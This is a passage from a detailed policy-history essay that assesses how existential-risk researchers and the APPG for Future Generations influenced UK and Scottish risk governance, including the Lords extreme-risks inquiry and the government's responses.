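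In 2018 experts were still discussing the idea. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American charity that also works on biosecurity, reports that private-sector representatives at a London meeting that June worried about the lack of international standards for assessing biological risks. Without such standards, insurers would find it hard to set a premium. The United States had meanwhile chosen to have officials review risky proposals case by case. No government appears to have made such insurance compulsory.

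### The report for Finland's foreign ministry

*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, by Farquhar, Halstead, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2017), had government support from the start. Finland's foreign ministry funded the project, advised on it and hosted a workshop in Helsinki. That workshop and others in Oxford produced more than 100 proposals, which the team reduced to three with the help of over 50 researchers and policymakers. The proposals it dropped included research funding, a forecasting body and protection for whistleblowers, all similar to items in the 2014 brief. The 2017 report was far more selective than that brief, and it assessed the likely effect and political difficulty of each recommendation.

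The first recommendation concerned research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Its gravest known danger is "termination shock". If a thick layer of particles were offsetting severe warming and a war stopped anyone from renewing it, temperatures would jump. Small outdoor tests don't carry this danger, but no treaty had been designed for the research, and the authors suspected that the lack of agreed rules was holding back safe work. They wanted diplomats to raise the issue and move towards codes of conduct, and took no position on rules for actual use. Little came of this at the UN. Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to consider the subject in 2019 and again in 2024, but withdrew its proposal both times because countries could not agree.

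The second recommendation was to plan and rehearse an international response to a severe engineered pandemic. Existing exercises mostly dealt with natural outbreaks within one country or region, and those about deliberate attacks usually involved known diseases such as plague. Farquhar and colleagues had in mind the US government's 2002 purchase of enough smallpox vaccine for every citizen, made partly because an exercise had exposed how unprepared the country was. They suggested starting with a discussion exercise among states that already trusted each other, since a realistic one would reveal what each could and could not do. In 2021 NTI and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise about an engineered strain of monkeypox, but it was a private initiative, and nothing in it suggests that the Finnish report influenced it.

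The third recommendation was to get more international attention for existential risk, through UN statements, further reports, training courses, a UN office for the subject or representatives for future generations. These ideas were meant to set the agenda, and the authors acknowledged that it was "entirely possible" that every one of them could succeed and "lead to no tangible results". They had already taught a session at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The UN took up future generations again some years later, by which time many other organisations were campaigning for it.

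Finland's role is good evidence that a ministry was interested enough to pay for advice. But the advice was addressed to the international community as a whole, so it had no Finnish law or budget to change.

### Why the project ended

In July 2016, before the report came out, CEA merged the project and three other largely separate teams under a single management. MacAskill (2016), in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, explained that the old structure had led to duplicated work and slow decisions. He expected to drop or play down the project's name. He also wrote, a month after the UK voted to leave the EU, that events in British politics had left the policy plans "in flux".

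CEA decided later that year not to expand its policy work. It told donors in *Fundraising for 2017* that it did not see how to scale the work up, might not be the right organisation for some of it, and could get most of the value by responding to good opportunities as they arose. It also listed as a mistake that the project had been "insufficiently focused", which fits the leaders' habit of trying one approach after another.

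CEA made larger claims in the same appeal. It believed it had helped policymakers set priorities affecting billions in annual spending, and it thought the UK or US government was likely to create a standing body to monitor AI, as CEA and others had recommended. Its evidence was conversations with colleagues in policy roles, and it named no budget that had changed. The Commons committee that heard from Cotton-Barratt did recommend such a body, but the UK did not set up its AI Safety Institute until 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had changed the politics of AI.

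According to *CEA update, February 2017*, CEA moved its policy work on existential and technological risks to FHI that month, and Farquhar went with it.

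## What did the parliamentary group for future generations achieve?

While the Global Priorities Project was winding down, three Cambridge students, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, proposed working from inside Parliament. They belonged to the Future of Sentience Society, which CSER had helped to set up in 2016, and wrote a paper on how the UK could represent people not yet born. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD), a campaign group, summarised it in *All parties for tomorrow* (2018). The paper made seven recommendations. The first, and the easiest place to start, was an All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG). The others included an assessment of long-term risks for every new law, a panel of expert advisers, and a select committee drawn from both Houses.

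The APPG for Future Generations held its first meeting in October 2017 and elected Daniel Zeichner, a Labour MP, as chair. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk hoped that challenging political short-termism would improve discussion of future generations, "and hence existential risk". Students and volunteers ran the group for its first year and a half. They held an event about every three months, but few parliamentarians attended.

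### Money, members and a popular phrase

Paid staff took over in March 2019. According to Sam Hilton's 2020 report, the next 15 months cost about £38,000. Of this, £29,250 paid for Hilton to work four days a week and £7,300 for Caroline Baylon, who had worked on defence and foresight, to work one. The money came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hilton put the true cost nearer £80,000, because both could have earned more elsewhere. The following 13 months cost £63,500, as the group had hired Natasha Brian full-time.

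Membership rose from 23 MPs and peers in March 2019 to 75 in April 2020 and 100 in January 2021. Over 50 parliamentarians attended the annual meeting in 2020, compared with eight the year before. Joining requires no commitment, so the number of highly engaged members is more useful. By mid-2021, Brian and Hilton considered seven MPs highly engaged.

Hilton also reported that parliamentarians used the phrase "future generations" 40% more in debates over the group's first 15 staffed months. He counted the phrase relative to the word "and", so longer debates alone do not explain the rise. But some of the rise came from debates on the group's own Future Generations Bill, and he could not separate those debates from the rest. Twenty peers spoke in favour of the bill, whose name contains the phrase, on a single day in March 2020.

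The timing also weakens the case that the group caused the increase. Since the group was founded, use of the phrase had risen to about 2.5 times its earlier level. If it grew by 40% after the staff arrived, it must have already grown by nearly 80% when volunteers were holding a poorly attended event every few months. Something else probably drove most of the increase. Concern about climate change is an obvious candidate, and politicians also talk about future generations when they discuss pensions or government debt. Even if the group had caused the rise, that would show only that its language had spread.

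### An unpublished inquiry and an unpassed bill

The group's main research project was an inquiry into long-term thinking in policy-making. Its witnesses included former heads of the civil service, a former ambassador to NATO and the economist Angus Deaton. The Carnegie UK Trust, a charity that works on wellbeing, submitted a response. Hilton expected the inquiry's report to have about as much impact as the reports of FHI and CSER. The staff planned to publish it in early 2021, then extended the inquiry to hear more speakers. By December 2025 the report was still unpublished, and Hilton described the near-final draft as good but dated. Some parliamentarians may have learned from the sessions, but officials never received any recommendations from the inquiry.

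The Future Generations Bill took more staff time than any other project, about a quarter in both periods. Lord Bird, who founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine sold by homeless people, led the campaign and co-chaired the APPG. The group helped to put together the first draft. Geraghty (2020), in *Future Generations Bill is "the start of a movement"*, lists its main provisions:

- a test of every new policy for its effects on future generations;
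- national wellbeing goals, agreed by a citizens' assembly;
- a UK commissioner for future generations;
- a parliamentary committee on the subject;
- budgets that measure and increase spending on prevention.

Bird based the bill on a 2015 Welsh law, which had already created a commissioner. CSER says the bill also drew on the students' paper. At the launch, Martin Rees warned that it is "very hard" to pass such bills, which individual members introduce without government backing.

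The first version of the bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2019 election. During the campaign, about 350 candidates, including the prime minister, Boris Johnson, signed a pledge to support a bill. In March 2020 Johnson's government said it could not support the bill "as it stands". The secretariat then helped redraft it to appeal to Conservatives, and in 2021 Bird reintroduced it in the Lords while Simon Fell, a Conservative MP, took a version to the Commons. No version has become law. Labour and the Greens promised a similar bill in their 2019 manifestos, but no UK government did. Brian and Hilton themselves suggested in 2021 that the group should concentrate less on the bill and look for smaller changes in the same direction.

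Future Check, a small project that the APPG for Future Generations supported with the School of International Futures, tried out part of the idea without a law. Volunteers examined proposed laws for long-term effects in more than 40 areas and reported their findings to parliamentarians.

### The Lords committee and the promised review

In early 2020 Rees and 16 other members of the APPG asked the House of Lords for a special committee on how the UK prepares for future risks. The Lords agreed that spring, and it was one of only three such committees set up that year. Hilton had nearly finished a report in which he admitted to "almost no impact" when the news came. He still wrote that the group had not changed any UK policy or law, which was correct because a committee can only make recommendations.

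The group has a good claim to credit for this committee. Its members made the request, and Hilton knew of nobody else who was asking for an inquiry into risk in general. Covid-19 surely helped. Peers might well have investigated pandemic planning anyway, but without the group they would have been less likely to cover other disasters too. It is harder to divide the credit between the APPG and CSER, because Rees belonged to both.

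The evidence on the second success is more mixed. Hilton and Baylon wrote a paper on the lessons of Covid-19 for risk management as research affiliates of CSER. In November 2020 Cabinet Office staff emailed them to say that the government would review the method behind its national risk assessment, and the government promised this publicly in March 2021. The email shows that officials took an interest in the paper, though they may already have been planning a review. Brian and Hilton would have put the chance of a review without the paper at under 10% before it was written, but afterwards they put it at about a third.

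The group also made introductions, whose effects are harder to measure. It put CLTR in touch with civil servants, and put biosecurity researchers from FHI and Imperial College London in touch with Conservative MPs.

### The Scottish commissioner

The group made its largest claim about Scotland. Philippa Whitford, a Westminster MP for the Scottish National Party (SNP), became interested in the bill after one of the group's events and wanted a Scottish version. The secretariat introduced her to Sophie Howe, the Welsh commissioner, and helped her draft a resolution, which the SNP conference passed by a large majority in November 2020. The SNP, which governed Scotland, promised a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill in its manifesto for the May 2021 election. Two Green politicians then joined the government, one of them responsible for appointing a future generations commissioner. Brian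 and Hilton gave the APPG 95% of the credit and estimated a 95% chance that the change would not have happened without it. They knew of charities that campaigned on sustainable development, but none that advocated for future generations.

This account has some independent support. News Direct's conference listing, *SNP conference, Saturday 28*, includes an event on future generations hosted by Whitford, with Howe as a speaker. The APPG for Future Generations had also listed a Scottish bill among its projects in August 2020. An MP from Scotland's governing party could put a resolution to the party's conference, which a charity could not do.

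But the charities had asked for much the same thing. In October 2020, a month before the conference vote, *Scotland for a Fairer World* (2020), from Scotland's International Development Alliance, called for a "Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill", the exact title the SNP later used. The Alliance, which represents more than 200 organisations, wanted public bodies to consider the short- and long-term effects of their decisions, and wanted an independent commissioner to support and monitor those bodies. In January 2021 a joint letter to the First Minister, available from Foundation Scotland (2021), called for a law requiring public bodies to take "full account" of how their choices would affect sustainable development in the short and long term. The second half of the SNP's manifesto promise repeats the letter's wording almost exactly. The first half, on the long-term consequences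 for people's wellbeing, may have come from Whitford's resolution.

Scotland's International Development Alliance (2022) says that it and over 70 other organisations pressed all the parties for such a law before the election, and that many parties agreed. At a meeting recorded in the Scottish Parliament's *Towards a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill* (2022), the head of Oxfam Scotland credited the Alliance and its members with the manifesto promises. The minutes do not mention the APPG. On its page *Wellbeing & sustainable development*, the Alliance also counts the 2021 commitment as a success for itself and its partners. These organisations have as much reason to claim credit as the APPG. Their dated requests are better evidence than their later recollections, and the match in title and wording is close.

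The government did not keep the promise. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025), it consulted on a bill in December 2023, then decided not to proceed because it preferred to reform its National Performance Framework, a set of goals for public policy. Carnegie UK (2025) wrote that ministers had "reneged". Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own bill in March 2025. It would have created a commissioner and required public bodies to take account of wellbeing and sustainable development, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025).

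By then the Scottish Parliament was trying to limit the number of commissioners. In September 2025 it accepted a recommendation against creating new commissioners whose main job was advocacy. The committee that examined Boyack's bill supported its aims, but a majority advised against taking it further, citing doubts about its cost and effectiveness. On 22 January 2026 members rejected the bill by 91 votes to 25 (Scottish Parliament, 2026). Pickering reports in *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill* that the SNP voted against it despite the party's manifesto promise.

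Boyack hoped that the government elected in May 2026 would take up the idea. The Scottish Government's *Programme for Government 2026 to 2031* lists nine bills for its first year. None of them concerns future generations, and one may merge or abolish existing public bodies. Ministers could still introduce a bill before 2031, but for now the proposal has moved back from the third of the five steps, a promise, to the second.

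### The revised scores

Hilton revised the group's scores in December 2025, a month before the Scottish vote. He combined the Lords committee with the review of risk assessment, so the 2025 risk figures cover more than the 2021 figures.

| Claim | Score | 2021 report | 2025 retrospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK risk assessment (from 2025, also the Lords committee) | Impact | High | Medium, with a question mark |
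| | Attribution | 85% | 50% |
| | Counterfactual | 67% | 67% |
| Scottish commissioner | Impact | Medium | Low |
| | Attribution | 95% | 45% |
| | Counterfactual | 95% | 95% |

On risk, Hilton lowered the impact score because the improvements he could find were real but modest, and many were hidden from public view. He lowered the attribution score because others, such as CLTR, had worked to get the government to adopt the recommendations. Half the credit is plausible for starting the committee, but generous if it also covers later changes, to which many witnesses and organisations contributed. The counterfactual score of 67% may be about right for a broad Lords inquiry, but it looks high for a review that officials might already have been planning.

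For Scotland, Hilton reduced the impact score because less had changed than he expected. He cut attribution from 95% to 45% because other organisations had kept up pressure since 2021. That would be a sensible reason to share credit for a law, had one passed, but work done after May 2021 could not have caused the original promise. The better reason for the cut is that the Alliance and its partners were already campaigning in 2020. On that evidence, 45% is defensible for the promise, though perhaps still high.

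The 95% counterfactual score, which Hilton left unchanged, is much harder to believe. A low attribution score can go with a high counterfactual one if every contributor was essential, but dozens of organisations were asking for a law with the same title and other parties had agreed to it. The SNP might well have made a similar promise without Whitford's resolution. The resolution probably improved the odds and may have added the words on long-term wellbeing. That would justify a much lower counterfactual score. After the vote in January 2026, the impact score should be lower too.

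In 2021 Brian and Hilton estimated that the group achieved a major policy success for every £35,000 it spent. They counted three successes (the Lords committee, the promised review and the Scottish promise) at a total cost of about £100,000. Without the Scottish promise, the group secured a committee and contributed to some improvements in risk assessment for that money. This could still be good value, since a year-long inquiry by a dozen peers with official staff would be expensive for a charity to arrange.

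### What the staff learned

The APPG depended on very few people. Hilton stepped back in early 2021 after failing to raise enough money to expand, and Brian resigned in March 2022. Baylon took over and was working full-time by the end of that year. In January 2024 she went to the United States because of a family emergency, and the group could not afford a replacement. An APPG must hold meetings and maintain its membership list to stay registered, so the group's registration lapsed in March 2024. The group returned in November 2025, after Baylon resumed work. Hilton thought he could have done little to prevent the lapse, but money for temporary cover would have helped.

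The group's focus also changed with its staff. Hilton had concentrated on risk management and pandemics, whereas Baylon was interested in defence and foresight. The group lists the creation of a cross-party foresight group in Ukraine's parliament in May 2022 as one of its successes, and it later worked on scenarios for Ukraine in 2040. Hilton did not score this work because he had not taken part in it, but he thought that funders interested in existential risk might for a time have paid for work that did not closely match their aims, and that he should have warned them more clearly.

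Hilton also concluded that promises need follow-up. He had feared that the group's gains would disappear without its own staff, and was relieved to find that other organisations had continued the work. Follow-up was not enough in Scotland, where the APPG helped with an event on future generations in March 2022 (Scotland's Futures Forum, 2022) and the Alliance convened a working group that September. The campaign continued for more than three years but lost the vote by a wide margin because ministers no longer wanted the law.

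Hilton later thought that more specific requests might have achieved more, and the group's record supports him. For the Lords committee, the group asked one institution for one inexpensive decision, and this work fell in a category that took about 5% of staff time, excluding some background research. The bill took five times as much staff time and would have changed how every department makes policy. Even if the bill had passed in full, it might have disappointed its supporters. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales found that the Welsh law had changed some decisions but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended".

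However, the specific requests that officials accept most easily are for things they were about to do anyway. In 2021 Hilton advised other campaigners to push on doors "that will open if pushed", but added that there was no benefit in pushing for what would happen regardless. It is hard to tell the two apart from outside government, and five years later he still could not say whether the Cabinet Office's review would have happened anyway.

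## Did the Lords inquiry change how the UK prepares for extreme risks?

Martin Rees and other members of the APPG for Future Generations had asked for the Lords committee that examined the UK's risk planning system. The civil servant who ran the system told the peers that other countries had seen it as a model before Covid-19.

### How the UK assesses national risks

The main document is the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified assessment of the most serious dangers to the country. The 2019 edition covered about 130 of them. At the time of the inquiry the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, oversaw a new edition every two years. The House of Lords report describes the procedure:

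1. Each government department looks for dangers in its own policy area.
2. For each danger it writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which lies somewhere between the worst thing that could happen and the most likely outcome.
3. Independent expert groups review the scenario.
4. The department scores the scenario from one to five for likelihood and from one to five for impact. Each extra point means ten times as likely, or ten times as harmful.
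5. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser and committees of officials and ministers approve the results.

For each risk, one department takes charge of preparing. The secretariat could press departments but had no power to audit their plans. The government gives the classified risk assessment to Local Resilience Forums, in which councils, emergency services and the NHS plan for their own areas. It publishes a less detailed version, the National Risk Register.

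This procedure suits floods better than rare global disasters. The scenario leaves out the worst case by design. The impact scale stops at five, so a disaster far above the top threshold scores no higher than one just over it. Likelihood scores covered only the next two years. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 2% chance of happening over two years, but 14% over fifteen. Each government sees the two-year figure and can reasonably leave the problem to its successor.

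Covid-19 exposed a different weakness, in the government's planning. Ministers had ranked a pandemic as a top-tier security risk for a decade, but their plans concentrated on influenza, and the 2017 risk register estimated that a new infectious disease might cause up to 100 deaths. A better register would not have helped much unless somebody had also checked the plans.

### Rees's proposal

Each year the House of Lords sets up a few special committees, which spend about a year on one subject and then dissolve. Members suggest subjects and the Liaison Committee chooses among them. For 2020 it had 24 proposals, several of which mentioned Covid-19 (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *A Covid-19 Committee*). Its chair later explained in a debate that it paused the process in April so that the House could concentrate on the pandemic (republished by Parallel Parliament, 2021).

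Rees made his case on 13 July. The transcript, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020), shows how he adapted CSER's concerns to his audience. He called Covid-19 a "wake-up call" and listed other dangers that might arrive with little warning, such as a collapse of the electricity grid, a cyberattack, or the accidental or deliberate release of a pathogen. Rees argued that multiplying their likelihood by their consequences, as an insurer would, justified a premium of billions or tens of billions of pounds, and that current spending was "peanuts in comparison". He did not use the word "existential" or mention the APPG, but said 21 peers had expressed interest.

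Earl Howe, a Conservative on the Liaison Committee, supported the idea but wanted the inquiry to avoid Covid-19 because so many others were already looking into it. Rees agreed at once. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary with links to CSER, was promoting a different inquiry that morning, into the UK's net zero carbon emissions target. On 29 July, the Liaison Committee put only two proposals to the House, Rees's and one on sport and recreation (Parallel Parliament, 2020). So the choice was made that summer, and the House appointed the committee on 15 October.

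Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the committee, later credited Rees with suggesting it after Covid-19 struck, in a debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Under Kingdon's theory, a proposal should predate the shock that gets it adopted. The APPG had been arguing for more long-term thinking since 2017, but the request for this committee came while the virus was spreading.

### Members and witnesses

Rees and Browne took two of the committee's twelve seats. Browne was by then a research affiliate of CSER. Specialist advisers help committees find witnesses and interpret evidence. This committee's adviser, David Alexander, came from outside the existential-risk field, as a professor at University College London who works on emergency planning and disaster reduction. The official remit, "disruptive national hazards", was also conventional. The UK Parliament's *Lords Committee to consider hazardous risks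 to the United Kingdom* (2020) gave flooding, heatwaves and pandemics as examples.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) sent two of the 99 written submissions. CSER says its executive director, Catherine Rhodes, answered questions on biosecurity, and its academic programme manager, Simon Beard, answered questions on technological risk. Cassidy Nelson of the Future of Humanity Institute also gave evidence, so the two centres provided at least three of the 85 witnesses. This was good access for two small university centres, but most of the evidence came from former chief scientific advisers, military officers, insurers, charities and local emergency planners.

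Rees may have influenced his colleagues more than the witnesses did. One member told the Lords that Rees's writing had encouraged him to join, in the hope of tackling "extreme and existential risks", particularly from technologies such as artificial intelligence. He said he found, however, that the system rarely looked more than two years ahead (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

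### CSER's submission and the final report

CSER's main submission was *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues. The committee had asked witnesses what they understood by "extreme risk", and Avin and colleagues limited the term to global catastrophic and existential risks. They urged the peers to ensure that official assessments could handle both. The peers preferred their own much broader definition, and one of their thirty recommendations concerns emergency flood plans for reservoirs.

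Avin and colleagues and the peers were closer on method. Avin and colleagues called it "dangerously simplistic" to study one hazard at a time, because the harm an earthquake does depends on what people have built. They recommended strengthening systems that many disasters would strain, such as power and food supplies, and more regular, open horizon scanning across different areas of risk. The peers criticised the government for neglecting disasters that spread from one system to another. They wanted officials to score the country's vulnerability to each risk as well as its likelihood, and to make more use of foresight methods. But other witnesses, including Tim Watson, a cyber security professor at Warwick, and the business group Resilience First, had also recommended general resilience, so the similarity is weak evidence of CSER's own influence.

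The choice of a classification scheme is a better test of CSER's influence, because the centre had its own. CSER's scheme, set out in a 2018 paper that Rees co-wrote, sorts catastrophes by the vital system they damage, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to stop it. The committee instead recommended grouping risks by categories from Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher. Either Rees didn't press for his own centre's scheme or his colleagues preferred another, and in both cases CSER did not control the report's method.

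The committee's recommendations do not mention global justice, which was one of CSER's two main themes, or arms control for military AI, on which CSER wanted the UK to take the lead. Rees had wanted the inquiry to look at the Treasury's discount rate, the yearly percentage by which officials mark down future costs and benefits. A high rate makes preventing a distant disaster look like poor value. In its recommendations, the committee criticised the Treasury for discouraging preventive spending but did not ask it to change the rate.

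Rios Rojas led CSER's second submission, *Foresight for unknown, long-term and emerging risks, Approaches and Recommendations*, which described foresight techniques that the government could use. The peers recommended more training in such techniques. The Government Office for Science was already teaching them to civil servants, so the request was easy to grant.

When the report appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed its call for offices "tasked with leading on global risk mitigation". That reading was generous, because the office the peers proposed would have monitored the UK's own preparedness for emergencies of all sizes.

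### "Future Proof"

In June 2021, as the committee was finishing its hearings, CLTR published the researchers' most detailed proposals in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), which included sections by specialists from FHI, CSER and elsewhere. Sam Hilton, who had run the APPG's secretariat until earlier that year, contributed the section on risk management.

Hilton's section argued that the UK was fairly good at identifying risks, but that nobody had the job of making sure ministers acted on them. It recommended the "three lines of defence", a structure that many companies use:

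- units of two to six civil servants in the relevant departments, to manage extreme risks from day to day;
- a Government Office of Risk Management under a Chief Risk Officer, who could assign risks to ministers and check their plans;
- an independent National Extreme Risks Institute, answerable to Parliament, to test the government's work and publish its own assessments.

Together with changes to the NSRA, this would cost £8.3 million a year. Ord and colleagues accepted that a new body might become isolated from the rest of government. As a cheaper alternative, they suggested that the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, could do the auditing instead, but they thought the office would lack expertise in extreme risks.

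The biosecurity proposals included making one body responsible for all biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. They also included a Biosecurity Leadership Council to bring together officials, scientists and companies, compulsory screening of DNA orders if voluntary screening left gaps, and a £3 million prize for software to help doctors identify unknown infections. The software would interpret metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens. If hospitals had used the technique routinely in early 2020, it would have shown that the first Covid-19 patients had a new virus related to SARS. The AI proposals included a unit to track technical progress, more experts in government, and a commitment to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

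The proposals with annual costs add up to about £53 million a year, including £35 million for computing power for AI safety and other socially useful research. Ord and colleagues compared spending on this scale with the cost of Covid-19 to the public finances, which they put at £339 billion. They did not estimate how far the plan would reduce the chance or cost of another disaster, so the comparison can't show whether it would be good value. The 2014 brief on technological risks also lacked such an estimate.

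Rees and Browne both endorsed *Future Proof* while sitting on the Lords committee. Less than six months later, the committee recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, independent of ministers and led by a "Government Chief Risk Officer". The office would audit departments, set standards and take advice from a council of experts. This proposal combines CLTR's second and third lines of defence in one body, and it is the best evidence that the researchers shaped a recommendation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because banks and large companies have long had chief risk officers and another witness could easily have suggested one. The peers also dropped CLTR's exclusive focus on extreme risks.

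### The government's reply

In March 2022, the Cabinet Office accepted nine of the inquiry's thirty recommendations outright, agreed with "the principle" of eighteen, deferred one and rejected two. One of the rejected recommendations would have made operators of vital infrastructure publish audited plans for keeping their services running, and the other would have paid volunteers for work they missed during an emergency.

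Some of the nine acceptances committed the government to very little. The committee had asked it to consider running a course for rising leaders, and it agreed to consider it. In three other cases it had already acted or promised to: it had set up a ministerial subcommittee on resilience, found money for Local Resilience Forums, and begun to revise its Biological Security Strategy. Agreement in principle could commit it to even less. Ministers supported the aim of an independent office, for example, but promised only to consider whether to have one.

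Several later documents show what became of these promises. The UK Government Resilience Framework of December 2022 set out reforms for the rest of the decade. The government published a new Biological Security Strategy in June 2023 and new editions of the National Risk Register in August 2023 and January 2025. In July 2025 it published a Resilience Action Plan and its first Chronic Risks Analysis, which deals with slow-moving problems such as antibiotic resistance.

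| Recommendation, December 2021 | Reply, March 2022 | Later action |
|---|---|---|
| An independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Chief Risk Officer | Agreed in principle; would consider it after other reviews | A Head of Resilience inside the Cabinet Office from 2022; no independent office by July 2025 |
| A target for spending on resilience | Agreed with the principle of investing | No target in the 2022 framework; a broader NATO target in June 2025 |
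| A five-year horizon for the NSRA, and 15-year assessments of some risks | Up to five years where possible; chronic risks to have their own method | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for deliberate attacks; Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025 |
| Publication of the less secret version of the NSRA, except where it would endanger national security | Agreed with sharing as much as possible | Fuller public registers in 2023 and 2025; the NSRA itself still classified |
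| A renewed Biological Security Strategy | Accepted; already under way | Published in June 2023, after the government missed its 2022 target |
| A yearly debate on the NSRA in both Houses, and a new joint committee | Accepted the debate; would welcome a committee's scrutiny | An annual ministerial statement instead, first made in December 2023 |

The changes to the NSRA reached the last of the five steps, because officials now use the new method. But they help less with the risks that most concern the centres. Over five years, a catastrophe with a 1% yearly chance still has only about a 5% chance of happening. The peers had wanted 15-year assessments for chronic risks, low-likelihood risks and the most serious risks, but the government's separate analysis covers only chronic risks. A sudden engineered pandemic is not a chronic risk, so officials would still assess it over a few years at a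 time.

The proposal for an independent office fared worst. In 2022 the Cabinet Office split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat into one unit for handling crises and another for building resilience, and put a Head of Resilience in charge of the longer-term work. This gave resilience a more senior advocate. But the Head of Resilience works for ministers and so cannot audit them in public, whereas CLTR had wanted a Chief Risk Officer mainly to hold ministers to account.

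The spending target resembles earlier recommendations, but this is weak evidence that they influenced it. In June 2025 the UK and its NATO allies agreed to spend up to 1.5% of national income by 2035 on infrastructure, civil preparedness and other security needs, as part of a larger commitment on defence. Ord and colleagues had suggested a spending commitment modelled on NATO's, and the Lords had asked for a target. But NATO members acted because of Russia's war in Ukraine and American pressure, and probably would have done the same without either report.

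On biosecurity, the government's wording is closer to CLTR's. The 2023 strategy announced a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, and CLTR had proposed a body with that name and much the same purpose two years earlier. The Lords had not recommended one. Ord and colleagues had named the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council as a possible model, so officials might have thought of the title themselves, but the matching name is stronger evidence of influence than a shared belief in better planning. In October 2024 the government also issued voluntary guidance for companies on screening DNA orders.

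### Was this a good result for a select committee?

Meghan Benton and Meg Russell estimated that governments implement about 40% of select committee recommendations, based on seven House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. The rate was about a third for recommendations that asked for major policy changes. The 40% estimate offers a rough standard for judging the Lords inquiry's influence.

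The Lords committee would match the 40% if the government carried out twelve of the committee's thirty recommendations. The nine the government accepted outright and three of the eighteen it accepted in principle would be enough. Judging by the six in the table, the committee may have come close. The government carried out one in full and a good part of another, made some progress on two more, and has not created the independent office. The sixth, the NATO target, is a doubtful case. These six are among the more important recommendations, which Benton and Russell would expect to succeed less often.

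However, the standard is not a perfect fit. Commons committees last for a whole parliament and can call ministers back, which this Lords committee could not do, though others in the Lords did some follow-up. In January 2024 the Senior Deputy Speaker wrote to Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for resilience, about the inquiry (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Letter from the Senior Deputy Speaker to the Rt Hon Oliver Dowden*, 2024). The 40% figure also counts recommendations that governments would have implemented anyway, and there were probably many of these after Covid-19.

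### Would Covid-19 have forced the same reforms?

Much of the programme was in place before the peers reported. In March 2021 the government published the Integrated Review, its long-term plan for security and foreign policy. It promised a national resilience strategy, a review of the NSRA's method and a stronger approach to biological security. It also said the UK should prepare for "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" threats, which is close to the researchers' language. The Lords report came nine months later, so it could not have caused any of these promises, although Hilton and other researchers had been in touch with the officials writing the review.

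The Cabinet Office's reply also said that officials had identified many of the improvements separately, from their own exercises and from other reports, including a National Audit Office report on preparedness for Covid-19. Several hundred people contributed to the review of the NSRA, and the Royal Academy of Engineering carried out a partly independent study. For the main promises, the dates support the government's account, although ministers have an interest in presenting reforms as their own idea.

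In July 2024 Baroness Hallett, chair of the public inquiry into the pandemic, published her first report, on the country's preparedness. She recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness and told the government to stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. Ministers would therefore have heard two of the central ideas of Rees's committee even without it, from a judge whose inquiry had much more public attention.

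But the Hallett report came too late to affect the first round of changes. Officials were revising the NSRA in 2021 and 2022, while the Lords committee was at work, and the peers suggested amendments in private talks with ministers. The Cabinet Office said it had worked closely with the committee on the review. Some changes, such as the longer horizon and the use of more than one scenario, match what the peers asked for. The Royal Academy of Engineering may have recommended them too, so the committee can claim some, but not most, of the credit.

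Covid-19 also explains the attention to pandemics better than the attention to other risks. A government responding only to the virus might have improved its pandemic plans without changing how it assessed other risks. Rees's proposal ensured that at least one parliamentary inquiry also looked at solar storms, cyberattacks and power cuts. But the Integrated Review shows that officials were already moving in that direction, so the 67% counterfactual score that Hilton gave the APPG for this work looks too high when applied to the reforms rather than the committee. Perhaps 20% would be easier to defend for the changes to the NSRA. For the new Biological Security Strategy, the score should be close to zero, at least as far as the Lords inquiry is concerned.

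By July 2025, the government still had not created an independent body to audit its preparations, although CLTR, the Lords committee and Hallett had all recommended some version of one and more than 200,000 people in the UK had died with Covid-19. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that Covid-19 made reform inevitable. Most of the other reforms helped ministers and officials assess risks better but left them to judge their own preparations. An independent auditor could have told the public when those preparations were inadequate, so ministers had less reason to want one.

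## How did existential-risk researchers figure in the UK's AI summit and safety institute?

In 2023 ministers set up a public body to test advanced AI. FHI and CSER had started giving Parliament evidence on AI six years earlier, and people from the centres helped to build the new body. It is hard to say whether it would have existed without them, because by the time ministers acted they had also seen ChatGPT, heard warnings from famous scientists and met the heads of the leading AI companies.

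### Groundwork, 2017 to 2021

A House of Lords committee studied AI from mid-2017 to April 2018 and received evidence from Bostrom and CSER. The committee asked that grant applicants consider misuse, but its report was mostly about data, jobs, skills and investment.

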